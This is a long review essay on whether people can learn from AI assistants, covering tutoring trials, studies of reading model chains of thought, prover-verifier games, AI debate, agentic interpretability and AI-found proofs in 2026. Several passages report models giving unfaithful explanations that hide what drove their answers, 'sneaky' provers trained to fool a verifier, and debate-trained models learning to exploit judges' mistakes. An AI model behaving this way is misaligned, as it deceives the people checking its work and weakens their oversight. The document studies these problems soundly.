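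One of the problems was (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. Someone who asks for the answer gets 5/16 and moves on, while someone who asks for a hint may be told to write both fractions in the bracket as eighths and still has to subtract and multiply. When she later solves (5/6 − 1/4) × (3/5 + 1/10) on her own, she has recently done every kind of step it needs except adding.

In the second experiment, 61 per cent of the people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers, and this group solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, about the same as people without AI. The few who had ignored the assistant solved 89 per cent. All these groups had done about equally well on the test beforehand, but it had only three easy questions, and people who choose not to take answers from an assistant are probably more motivated than most.

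### What separates the gains from the losses

The table shows these results alongside those of two more trials that Contractor and Reyes describe. In Berlin, Fischer and colleagues (2025) had 334 students read economics with an AI tutor. Some could use the tutor throughout, and others only after ten minutes of reading alone. Hou and colleagues (2026) gave 95 undergraduates lecture slides on construction engineering. Some also got an AI assistant, with or without a structured way of questioning it. All the figures are for unaided tests, in standard deviations above or below people who had no AI.

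| Learners | Help | Unaided result |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers, new library | GPT-4o, would write all the code | −0.74 |
| Adults, reading | GPT-5, gave answers on request | −0.42 |
| Adults, fractions (second experiment) | GPT-5, gave answers on request | −0.20 |
| School students, mathematics | Plain GPT-4 | −0.19 |
| School students, mathematics | GPT-4 with hints | −0.01 |
| Undergraduates, engineering | Assistant alone | +0.09 |
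| Undergraduates, economics | AI tutor after ten minutes of reading | +0.13 |
| Undergraduates, new topic | GPT-4o, used as they liked | +0.28, then +0.21 after a week |
| Undergraduates, economics | AI tutor throughout | +0.34 |
| Undergraduates, engineering | Assistant with structured questions | +0.86 |

A plain chatbot harmed learning in Turkey and helped it at Middlebury, so the software alone doesn't determine the result. The purpose of the task seems to matter a great deal. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main job was to learn, and gave them lottery tickets for correct test answers. Shen and Tamkin paid programmers a flat fee and told them to finish as fast as they could. Liu's participants were paid the same however they did, and 61 per cent of them mainly wanted answers, while the same share of Middlebury users mainly wanted explanations. Nobody has randomly varied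 the purpose while keeping everything else the same, so this is only a likely explanation.

How people use the time they save also matters. At Middlebury, students with and without AI worked for almost the same amount of time, but those with AI spent less of it writing and more of it reading and searching. Programmers who finished early went straight on to the quiz. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary students by Strömberg and colleagues (2026), in which most of the loss in exam scores came from AI users who rushed through their homework. Those who spent as long on it as students without AI did equally well on the exams.

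The best evidence on how people use an assistant comes from trials that give everyone the same assistant and randomly steer some of them towards working with it instead of taking its answers. Contractor and Reyes found six such trials, including the one in Turkey, and steering raised unaided scores in four of them. The methods that helped included withholding answers, making learners take notes and giving them a sequence of questions to ask, and the gains ranged from 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In one of the exceptions, German programming students learned no more from a tutor that guided them than from ordinary ChatGPT. In the other, written advice led British students learning Esperanto to paste in fewer questions, but their exam scores didn't improve.

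These trials suggest that learners retain what they have worked out or practised themselves, and that an assistant helps when it gets them past an obstacle and leaves the next step to them. VanLehn concluded much the same about human tutors. Asking for reasons is useful because learners can use a reason in the next step, which they often can't do with a bare answer.

It is less clear that the learner must attempt the problem before getting help. The programmers who fixed their own errors are evidence for this, but the two highest scorers started from finished code. At Middlebury, students who had ChatGPT both write and explain did no worse on the tests than those who mainly had it explain. Fischer's students, if anything, gained less when they had to wait ten minutes for the tutor, although they spent that time reading rather than solving problems. Perhaps the order matters little as long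 as the learner does the reasoning at some point. Most people who already have a finished answer will not do that reasoning, which may be why attempting the problem first looks so valuable.

Poor explanations are probably not the main obstacle to learning from language models. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people practised mathematics with hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no help. The gain was 17 per cent with ChatGPT's hints and 1.85 per cent with no help, and the difference between the two kinds of hints could have been due to chance. These learners got prepared hints and could not ask a chatbot for anything else. Students left to themselves vary in how they use AI. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) cites surveys of college students in science and engineering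 in which 54 per cent used AI to support their own reasoning and 46 per cent used it as a shortcut to answers.

### How good the studies are

Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 randomised trials by other researchers. They included only trials of students that compared AI with no AI, had at least 50 participants and tested people without help. The average gain was 0.19 standard deviations, with an uncertainty range of 0.08 to 0.29. That would put the average student who had used AI ahead of about 58 per cent of those who had not, a useful but modest improvement.

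The average is probably too favourable. Every estimated gain of 0.4 or more comes from a trial with fewer than 200 students, and the four trials with more than 500 range from a loss of 0.19 to a gain of 0.26. This pattern often appears when small trials with disappointing results go unpublished. The trials also differ widely in design. In Nigeria, teachers guided students' chatbot sessions, while in Sierra Leone, whole classes used Google's Gemini, in a mode designed for learning, for half of their weekly lessons. These were two of the larger trials, and both found gains of roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. Those gains may depend as much on what the schools had before as on AI.

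The biggest weakness of these trials is their short follow-up. Of the 14 that Contractor and Reyes list, only one separately tested what people remembered a week later. In it, 69 children and teenagers learned to program with Codex, an early OpenAI model. While using it, they did better than learners without it by 1.67 standard deviations. Without Codex, they scored almost exactly the same as the others at first, and perhaps slightly better after a week. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in British classrooms where human tutors checked a model's messages before pupils saw them. The paper says that measuring lasting effects would need a different kind of study.

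Few trials test whether learners can use an idea on a substantially different problem. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that one such trial found no effect. Fan and colleagues (2025) found that ChatGPT improved the essays of 117 people but made no detectable difference to how much they learned or how well they applied it elsewhere.

A separate analysis, *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, examined why some studies find larger effects than others. Effects did not differ reliably by subject, course length, type of test or model, even though GPT-4 reasons much better than GPT-3.5. The suggested explanation for the lack of difference between models is that the tasks rarely needed anything GPT-3.5 couldn't do. Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists, but the explanation makes sense, because a learner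 gains little from a more capable assistant if the older one can already explain the lesson correctly.

### Assistants at work

People at work use an assistant for much longer than an hour. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025) studied customer-support agents whose AI assistant suggested what to tell customers. Shen and Tamkin report that agents resolved 15 per cent more problems on average with the assistant. When it went down, agents who were used to it had to work alone, which provided an unplanned test of what they had retained. Contractor and Reyes describe the evidence as consistent with learning. As with the sales agents' tips, though, the support agents may have learned which phrases work without learning why.

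Other studies of workers have mixed results. Shen and Tamkin cite one in which AI improved people's performance reviews and welcoming emails, but their next unaided work was no better. In another, consultants without technical training could do data science with AI but not after losing access to it, so the researchers compared the AI to an exoskeleton. Contractor and Reyes cite two studies in which some people did retain improvements. In an experiment by Cruces and colleagues (2026), adults with less education kept some of their improvement. In one by Autor and colleagues (2026), patent lawyers used a drafting assistant, and senior lawyers did better afterwards without it, but junior ones didn't. Perhaps only the senior lawyers knew enough to see what was good about its drafts, as Vygotsky would have explained it, but a single result can't establish that.

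Workers can also lose skills they had before using AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors who examine the bowel with a camera and look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI was an image-recognition system that spots possible growths, not a language model. Four clinics in Poland began using it in late 2021, and the researchers compared examinations done without it in the three months before that and the three months after.

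Doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients before the change and 22.4 per cent after it, according to HMP Global Learning Network. This was a fall of 6 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. Romańczyk told Fortune that the result had surprised him, and guessed that doctors had come to rely too much on the system.

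The study was observational, so it can't show that AI caused the fall. It compared two periods and had no similar clinics that went without AI, so a change in the patients, the staff or the number of examinations per day could have produced some or all of the difference. For the same reason, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against blaming AI alone in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). The researchers wrote only that regular use "might reduce" detection. Three months is also a very short time to lose a skill acquired over years. If AI was responsible, the doctors may just have searched less carefully once they were used to its help, and could then probably recover quickly.

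### Ideas that people already had

In nearly all the trials, novices were taught known material. Trio has a manual, and textbooks cover CRISPR and first-year economics. GPT-5 is far better at mathematics than the average adult, but fractions are well within an adult's ability. The trials show that people can learn established ideas from a language model if they do enough of the thinking themselves, and that many people avoid that thinking when they can.

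Conveying an idea that no human has had is a different task. A student puzzled by ChatGPT's account of gene editing can open a book or ask a teacher, and someone can tell her if the account is wrong. With a new idea, the machine's explanation may be the only one, and it may depend on intermediate ideas that no person has worked out. A trial would also be hard to run, because someone would have to learn the idea from the machine before anyone could write the test. In every experiment here, the people who wrote the test already understood the material.

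## Experiments on following and judging machine reasoning

Someone who wants to learn an idea that only a machine has produced may have only the machine's writing to learn from. Before answering a hard question, most language models now write a chain of thought, which can run to thousands of words of planning, calculation and reconsideration. It reads like a person thinking aloud, so readers may be inclined to treat it as a record of how the model reached its answer and as a lesson in how to reach it themselves.

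Developers train reasoning models largely by rewarding correct final answers, according to *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026). This encourages any reasoning text that helps the model get the answer right, whether or not a person could follow it. The text can also leave out what influenced the answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the correct option was always A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions, and they gave plausible reasons that hardly ever mentioned the pattern.

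### Which sentence mattered

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which parts of a chain of thought a model relied on. They had two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, solve 15 easy arithmetic word problems. Then they deleted one sentence at a time from the reasoning and had the model regenerate a later one. If the new version meant something different, the later sentence had depended on the deleted one.

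Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 questions about these texts. They saw the chain of thought up to a certain sentence and chose which of four earlier sentences that sentence depended on. Only one of the four affected it, and a hint showed how the later sentence would have begun without that earlier one. The readers averaged 29 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, and the best reader scored 48 per cent. Neither taking longer nor having a scientific background helped. On half of the questions, at least half the readers chose the same answer, but that answer was right only 40 per cent of the time.

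In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The model wrote that each sprint is 60 metres, and this sentence depended on "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," though most people would expect it to depend on the earlier sentence that gave the length. This is probably because the length also appears in the problem itself, so the model could still find it there after the researchers deleted the sentence that repeated it. The "Hmm" remark contained no information about James, but it affected what kind of sentence came next.

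This helps explain the low scores, but it also limits what they mean. The readers could all follow the arithmetic. They failed to see how the text influenced the model, and a different next sentence need not lead to a different answer. The study is therefore good evidence that people can't work out a model's process by reading its chain of thought, but weak evidence that they can't learn from reading it. Readers scored 38 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 21 per cent for Qwen3. The Qwen3 score is worse than guessing, perhaps because sentences containing relevant facts drew readers to the wrong answer.

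### Text that helps models and text that people like

Researchers often train small models on the chains of thought of larger ones. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) tested whether the text that helps a model most is also the easiest for people to read. They trained four small models to answer questions about which events in a passage happened at the same time. The training data included raw chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1, summaries of them, explanations written afterwards, and short correct derivations that a program assembled from the relevant facts.

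The raw chains produced the most accurate model in three cases out of four, and the program's derivations helped the models least. But when 100 people rated the texts, 25 for each kind, they liked the derivations best overall and rated the raw chains lowest. Readers gave the raw chains 3.46 out of 5 for how well they understood the reasoning, compared with 4.55 for the summaries and 4.56 for the derivations. They rated the mental demand of the raw chains at 4.65, compared with 2.31 for the derivations.

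These are ratings, and people often say they understand something when they don't. A reader might feel comfortable with a summary because it leaves out the difficult part. The effort ratings are easier to believe, since people presumably know when they are tired.

Roytburg and colleagues measured usefulness more directly, though with small models in place of human readers. They collected about 84,000 chains of thought from 12 open models and showed a small model increasingly long portions of each one, up to the whole chain. After each portion, the small model had to finish the problem itself. A chain scored well if the small model could often reach the right answer from only part of it. The rankings changed fairly little when the researchers counted only the parts before the correct answer first appeared, so the small models were not just copying the answer.

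The most accurate of the 12 models, GPT-OSS-120B, came 11th on this measure. However, the rankings only loosely support the trade-off that Roytburg and colleagues describe between solving problems well and being useful to weaker readers. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, also among the four most accurate models, came first and third. Several of the most useful chains were also very long. Those from the second-placed model averaged 5,716 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), while those from one of the tersest models averaged 686. Many people would give up on the longer chains, though a small model can read them in moments.

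The study left out GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash because their makers release only summaries of the reasoning. People who use such models therefore usually read something closer to what Bhambri's participants preferred, but they can't compare it with the original reasoning.

### Rewarding solutions that a weaker model can check

If training for correct answers produces text that people can't follow, developers could also reward clarity. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried this at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), using models from the GPT-4 family and school arithmetic problems.

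They first trained a model for correct answers alone, without such a reward. Its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways, and later in training they became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct. Human contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was right. They were slower and less accurate with the trained model's solutions than with those it had written before the training. They did worst on the problems that the model itself could not reliably solve, which are the ones people most need to be able to check.

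The remedy was a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. It borrows its roles from interactive proofs, but none of their guarantees apply to these models. Each round has two stages:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from earlier rounds.
2. The prover practises two roles. In the "helpful" role it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts.

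The sneaky solutions then go into the verifier's next lesson, so it gradually becomes harder to fool.

Over the rounds, the contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions, although the game rewarded solutions for being clear to a small model, not to people. By the end, the solutions were about as easy to judge as they had been before training, and the prover solved many more problems, though still fewer than the model trained for correctness alone. The researchers call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

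The game's success depended on the capability gap between the two models. It worked when the verifier was trained with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak, unclear provers. With a verifier as large as the prover, the prover solved problems well but wrote unclear solutions. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a tiny verifier can't check anything and that an equal one is too easy for the prover to predict, though they admit they may have chosen poor settings for those sizes.

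The sneaky solutions also improved. In a pilot study, which the researchers say had design flaws, contractors became worse at spotting errors in these solutions as the rounds went on. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that ordinary training on human approval can also make a model's wrong answers more convincing to people.

The contractors only had to say whether a solution was correct, so the experiment tested verification, not understanding. The capability gap between contractor and model was also small, since most adults could have solved the problems given more than 45 seconds. And the method requires problems with known answers, because the game can't reward correct solutions without an answer to check them against.

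Kirchner and colleagues suggested avoiding the tax by letting one model reason without having to be readable and training a second to turn the result into readable text. The summaries that companies now show their users are similar, but a readable summary helps with checking only if it keeps the step that contains the error. Roytburg's study of chains of thought found that chains which helped small models finish a problem were also somewhat easier for small models to check in mathematics and logic, and less clearly so when the answer depended on facts. Evidence from human readers has grown much more slowly than evidence from small models.

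### Two models and a judge

A judge who can't check an argument alone might be able to with help from someone arguing the other side. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two equally capable models argue for opposite answers in front of a person who knows less than either. They hoped it would be harder to maintain a lie than to expose one.

In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues asked human judges questions about a story that only the debaters could read. The judges got 88 per cent right after a debate, compared with 60 per cent for people who had no help. This result is encouraging, but the judges mainly lacked information, which the debaters could supply by quoting the story. Later that year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues used language models as judges and found that when the debaters had no hidden text to draw on, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer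 directly.

Two later studies used human judges and questions about the real world. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 judges, half of whom were sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19. Two copies of GPT-4o debated claims such as that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones, and the judges could question them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known developments in science and technology. Their five experiments involved 507 people, each of whom read one debate.

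Both studies compared debate with a single adviser, a model that argued for one answer and was wrong half the time. The table shows the percentage of correct judgments before and after. Each question had two answer choices, so guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Study and question | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, the claim debated | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |
| Carro and colleagues, the claim debated | 41.3 → 57.6 | 51.3 → 48.8 |
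| Carro and colleagues, a related claim | 50.6 → 58.4 | – |

Debate helped in both studies, but the single adviser didn't. The gains from debate were modest. Carro's judges finished not far above chance, and part of their improvement may have come from starting so low. Their accuracy rose to 65.3 per cent when the researchers combined several judges' votes, weighting some more than others. The single adviser is also a harsh comparison, since few people would keep consulting an adviser who was wrong half the time.

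A single adviser can talk people out of a right answer. In Rahman's study, judges who started with the right answer and heard an adviser argue for the wrong one gave up the right answer in about half of the sessions. Judges who started wrong and heard a correct adviser changed their minds in about three-quarters. By contrast, students who had solved the bat-and-ball problem never gave up the right answer, which they could check with a simple sum. Someone at home can't easily check what a study of face masks found, so they have to judge the adviser's argument by how it sounds. An opposing model helps because arguing the other side leads it to point out what the first model left out.

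A judge can pick the right side without understanding why it is right. If one debater dodges a question or contradicts itself, a judge who notices will often choose correctly without learning anything about masks. Rahman's judges wrote reasons for their verdicts, but the accuracy figures are based only on the verdicts.

Carro and colleagues came closest to testing for insight. In some of their experiments, people read a debate on one claim and then judged another claim about the same subject. One debate, for example, was about whether the United States in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or had only paid for exploratory research. Readers then judged whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Correct answers rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent. Carro and colleagues say that the benefit transfers to related claims, but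 the rise was not statistically significant in their own test. Even a clear rise would have been weak evidence of insight, because a person could answer the second question just by learning from the debate that supersonic airliners once existed.

Developers may also come to use debate to train models. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which models trained by debating in front of a weaker model that acted as judge. The models got better at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Human judges make mistakes too, and a model trained against them for long enough might learn to exploit those mistakes.

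### Asking the model to teach

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes having the model teach people what it knows. With a chain of thought or a debate, readers have to work this out themselves. Interpretability is the study of how a trained network represents things and reaches its outputs. Researchers usually study this by inspecting the network's internal activity, as they did when they extracted concepts from AlphaZero. In agentic interpretability, the model talks with the user, keeps track of what she knows and where she is confused, and offers information without being asked to help her understand the model better.

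The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts saw only positions and moves. Kim and colleagues imagine a version of AlphaZero that could talk. It might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional play, introduce a concept under an invented name, set puzzles just beyond what the player can do alone, and answer questions about them. They borrow from Vygotsky the idea of setting tasks a learner can manage only with help. The use of invented names comes from earlier work in which some of the same researchers added new words to a model's vocabulary for ideas that don't quite match any human word, such as the model's concept of a good answer.

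Kim and colleagues propose this approach without an experiment showing that anyone learns more from it, and they discuss several difficulties. Each conversation depends on the user's replies, so two users never get the same lesson, which would make methods hard to compare. A lesson about something no human knows is also hard to verify. Finally, the approach relies on a cooperative model. A deceptive model could leave things out, so they recommend inspecting the network directly for safety-critical work.

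An honest model might mislead its user too. The models Turpin tested gave explanations that did not match the real reasons for their answers, and in conversation a model could tailor such explanations to what the user finds convincing. Kim and colleagues suggest a partial check, in which researchers alter the model's internal activity during a conversation and see whether its explanations fit the changes. The user's own understanding would still need a separate test, such as asking her to predict what the model will do in cases they have not discussed.

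### Distinctions without a human concept

Teaching of this kind assumes that the learner can form the concept. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) argue that language models may use some distinctions for which no adequate human concept exists. A hypothetical example is an internal feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception to a legal rule and a late branch in a computer program. A person might say that all four upset an expectation, but that phrase only approximates the more exact property by which the model groups them. Such a distinction differs from an idea that is merely new, such as the centaur, which people had never seen but could immediately understand as part man and part horse.

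Their formal argument is about counting distinctions, meaning ways to divide a network's possible internal states into two groups. Three states allow 2³ = 8 distinctions, and 300 states allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If the number of states is infinite, there are more distinctions than possible descriptions, since every description is a finite string of symbols. Real networks have a finite number of states, so each distinction can in principle be described, but most of the descriptions would be far too long to use.

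We can infer very little from this about what models actually do. By the same argument, nearly all sets of whole numbers have no finite description, but nobody has needed one of those sets to do arithmetic. Pierucci and colleagues accept that most possible distinctions are arbitrary, and that only experiments can show whether a trained model uses any that people lack concepts for. Models also learn mostly from text that people wrote, which should give them many human concepts.

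Pierucci and colleagues' better argument is about how researchers search for concepts in a network. Most methods start from a human idea, such as refusal or deception, and look for something inside the network that corresponds to it, so they tend to find human concepts whatever else is there. Pierucci and colleagues would instead have researchers look first for internal patterns that recur across many situations, then change them and see whether the model's behaviour changes in a specific and repeatable way. Researchers would try to say what a pattern means only after that. A pattern that had stable effects but that nobody could describe would be a candidate for a non-human concept.

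*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) offers the opposite, hopeful conjecture that few or no "alien concepts" are vital to what networks do. It reserves that term for concepts that no effort or translation could make understandable to people. The two positions are less opposed than they look, because Pierucci and colleagues count a distinction as foreign if people have no adequate concept for it available, even if they could form one later. A pattern that researchers can locate and manipulate but not describe might be of either kind, and the tests that Pierucci and colleagues propose can't distinguish the two. When Joseph Priestley isolated oxygen in 1774, he could make the gas and show what it did to a candle flame, but he described it as air without phlogiston, a substance that doesn't exist. Within a few years Antoine Lavoisier had supplied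 a better concept, which schoolchildren now learn.

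## Machine-written mathematics in 2026

Apart from the Go and chess players, nearly everyone in the studies described so far was learning or judging something that another person already knew. In 2026 mathematicians had to deal with proofs that language models had found and no person had seen before. Some of these proofs settled problems that people had been unable to solve for decades.

These cases are not experiments. Nobody tested the mathematicians before and after, and most of the evidence is what they said or published within a few weeks. But someone who has understood a proof can usually do things that are hard to fake, such as shortening it, explaining it to colleagues or saying where else its main idea would work.

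### What Lean checks

Several of these proofs came with a version written for the proof assistant Lean. Lean's kernel, a small part of the program, checks each step against basic axioms of logic, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. Programmers have written the kernel several times in different languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to let a false proof past all of them.

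Writing proofs this way used to be very slow. Floris van Doorn of the University of Bonn told the German magazine Spektrum that a single textbook page could take several days or even weeks (*Beweisprüfer und KI*). The mathematician Terence Tao says language models have greatly sped up both finding proofs and translating them into Lean. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) discusses how mathematicians should respond.

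A proof that passes is correct, but it proves only the Lean statement, which may not mean what people think it means. For example, suppose somebody asks Lean to prove that the numbers 2i − 1, added up from i = 0 to i = n, make n². In ordinary arithmetic this is false, because the first term is −1 and the total is n² − 1. But if the file defines i as a whole number from 0 upwards, Lean uses subtraction without negative numbers, so 0 − 1 is 0. The claim is then true, and Lean will accept a proof of it. So a person still has to read the statement and the definitions behind it, though these are usually much shorter than the proof.

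Lean also can't check whether a paper in English describes the same argument as the code. A reader who knows only that the code passed is certain of the result but doesn't understand why it holds, like the verifier in a zero-knowledge proof. Unlike that verifier, she could in principle study the whole argument, because the file contains it.

The table summarises the five main cases, using the latest evidence for each.

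| Result | Announced | Length | How checked | How far understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture, disproof | May | A few pages, once digested | Mathematicians read it | Thoroughly, by specialists |
| Navier–Stokes equations, breakdown | 8 September | 166 pages; 616,000 lines of Lean | Lean | Approach partly familiar; paper very hard to learn from |
| OpenAI's mass release | 6 October | Hundreds of manuscripts | Lean, for some | Unclear for most |
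| Yang–Mills theory, existence | 26 October | 1,147 pages; about 1 million lines of Lean | Lean; five physicists checked the statement | Not fully, by the physicists' own account |
| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November | About 17 million lines of Lean | Lean, with several checkers | Not fully by anyone |

### A disproof that people absorbed

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives surprisingly many if it is scaled correctly. If neighbouring points are one unit apart, a point in the middle of a large grid has only four others at distance 1, but it has 16 at distance √65, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 puts those 16 points at distance 1.

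Numbers that can be written as a sum of two squares in more ways give more pairs, and with them the total grows slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed ε > 0, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this by showing that, for some fixed ε > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+ε) pairs.

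Nine mathematicians then published a shorter proof, together with their individual comments. As Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, explain, one can treat the points of a grid as numbers of the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Erdős in effect stayed in this one number system and used more and more prime numbers. The model kept the primes fixed and moved through larger and larger number systems. In these systems, each number corresponds to a list of f points in the plane, and the argument goes roughly as follows:

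1. Find many numbers whose f points all lie exactly one unit from the origin.
2. Collect all the numbers of a suitable kind whose f points lie within some fixed distance of the origin.
3. Add a number from step 1 to one that lies well inside this collection. The result is also in the collection, and each of its f points has moved by exactly one unit.
4. Keep only the first point in each list. This leaves a set of points in the plane, and the unit distances survive.

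Both the number of points and the number of pairs grow exponentially with f. If there were 10^f points and 12^f pairs, for example, the number of pairs would always be the number of points raised to the power of about 1.08. In the mathematicians' version, the power exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but that is enough to refute the conjecture.

The mathematicians evidently understood the model's argument well enough to simplify it. The argument controlled many primes at once, and Will Sawin saw after reading it that one prime was enough. Alon and colleagues call the original argument "unnecessarily subtle" in retrospect. The new version takes a few pages, and anyone with a graduate course or two in algebraic number theory should be able to follow it.

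Sawin also explained why people had missed the idea. With any single number system, the calculation gives the same result Erdős got, so nothing suggests that a different system would help. The advantage appears only when the systems keep growing. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample and thought of letting the systems grow, but he found the prospect "very scary" because there were so many choices to make and such attempts often fail.

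Sawin then tried the idea on two related questions, one about the number of different distances among n points and one about unit distances in three dimensions, and found serious obstacles in both. For the first question, each suitable prime improves the result by a factor only slightly above 1, which doesn't make up for what is lost in arranging for that prime to be suitable. He didn't solve a new problem, but he could explain in detail why the method would be hard to apply there, which he probably couldn't have done by memorising the proof. Of the 2026 cases, this comes closest to passing the test of a new problem. The nine mathematicians also pass much of the explanation test, since they wrote a version that others can learn from.

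The model's chain of thought helped them somewhat. Arul Shankar could see from it that the model had spent most of its effort trying to disprove the conjecture, and that it had worked methodically once it reached the crucial idea. But the text did not fully explain why the model had used a slightly more awkward family of number systems than it needed. The only clue was a line about possible "nuisances" in the simpler family.

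### How far ahead was the model?

Specialists may have absorbed the disproof easily because it was not far from what they already knew. Melanie Matchett Wood believes the same group would have found a counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one as they spent on the model's proof. No one had a reason to assemble that group, since most experts thought the conjecture was true. Tsimerman warns against this kind of hindsight, because a finished proof often looks obvious.

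Timothy Gowers, who won a Fields Medal in 1998, suggested a way to measure how hard a proof is to find. Experts would receive hints, written as economically as possible in zeros and ones, until they could reconstruct the proof. If the hints are k bits long, an expert could manage without them by trying all 2^k possibilities, so Gowers proposes 2^k + t as a rough measure of difficulty, where t is the time needed to work out the proof from the hints. Ten bits of hints would replace about a thousand guesses, and forty bits about a trillion.

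For the unit distance problem, the first hint might be to look for a counterexample. That takes one bit, although Gowers would count it as more because it was so unexpected. Another hint might be to generalise Erdős's grid, and a third to try number systems of increasing size while keeping the primes bounded. Gowers, who admits he is "speculating wildly", thinks the whole series would be fairly short, and shorter than the one for the distinct distances proof that Larry Guth and Nets Katz found without AI.

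If Gowers is right, the model's main advantages were wide knowledge and persistence in an unpromising search, and a reader who is given the answer doesn't need that persistence. A proof that needed a very long series of hints would be harder to absorb, even with a good explanation.

Even here, how much people understood depended on the reader. Gowers wrote that he lacked the background in algebraic number theory to assess the disproof in detail. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, asked whether it had taught mathematicians anything new about geometry and answered with a "moderated yes". The disproof showed that number theory is more useful for such questions than people had suspected, but it supplied no powerful new geometric tools.

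### A paper "not written for humans"

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down, for instance by reaching infinite speed at some point after a finite time. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that it can, and released a paper, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026), and a Lean version of the proof. The mathematician Alexander Gamburd, writing soon afterwards in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), reports that about ten thousand software agents produced the proof in 88 hours. He adds that, as far as was publicly known, nobody had yet read all 166 pages.

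In September 2026, two weeks after the release, mathematicians had learned very little from the paper. James Maynard of the University of Oxford told NPR that it had been very hard to extract "any human understanding" from it (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said that the paper "is not written for humans", but thought the proof could help the field after serious rewriting.

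The approach behind the proof was less foreign than the paper itself. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent years constructing, by hand, flows that break down. According to Scientific American, their method uses an outside force acting on the fluid, which most experts leave out of the equations because they expected it to make no difference. In August, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, with help from Anthropic's models, used the method to show that the simpler equations for a fluid without friction break down. Gamburd reports that Buckmaster explained the main ideas of their work to Tao in half an hour by phone.

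A specialist who already knew this work had a good chance of recognising the strategy of OpenAI's proof. According to a second-hand report, the mathematician Scott Armstrong wrote in October that specialists had largely grasped the idea. The claim is plausible, but this report is much weaker evidence than the published digestion of the unit distance proof. A specialist who knew the strategy would also still have to work through most of the proof's 166 pages.

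On 6 October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the proof in the paper does not correspond to the one Lean had checked, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

This probably doesn't affect whether the theorem is true, but it matters a lot to anyone trying to learn from the paper. A mathematician who gets stuck on page 90 would normally assume that the fault is hers, because Lean has checked the result. But if the code proves the theorem in another way, the step might be wrong, and the code might not contain the missing detail.

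### Hundreds of papers, and a thousand pages of physics

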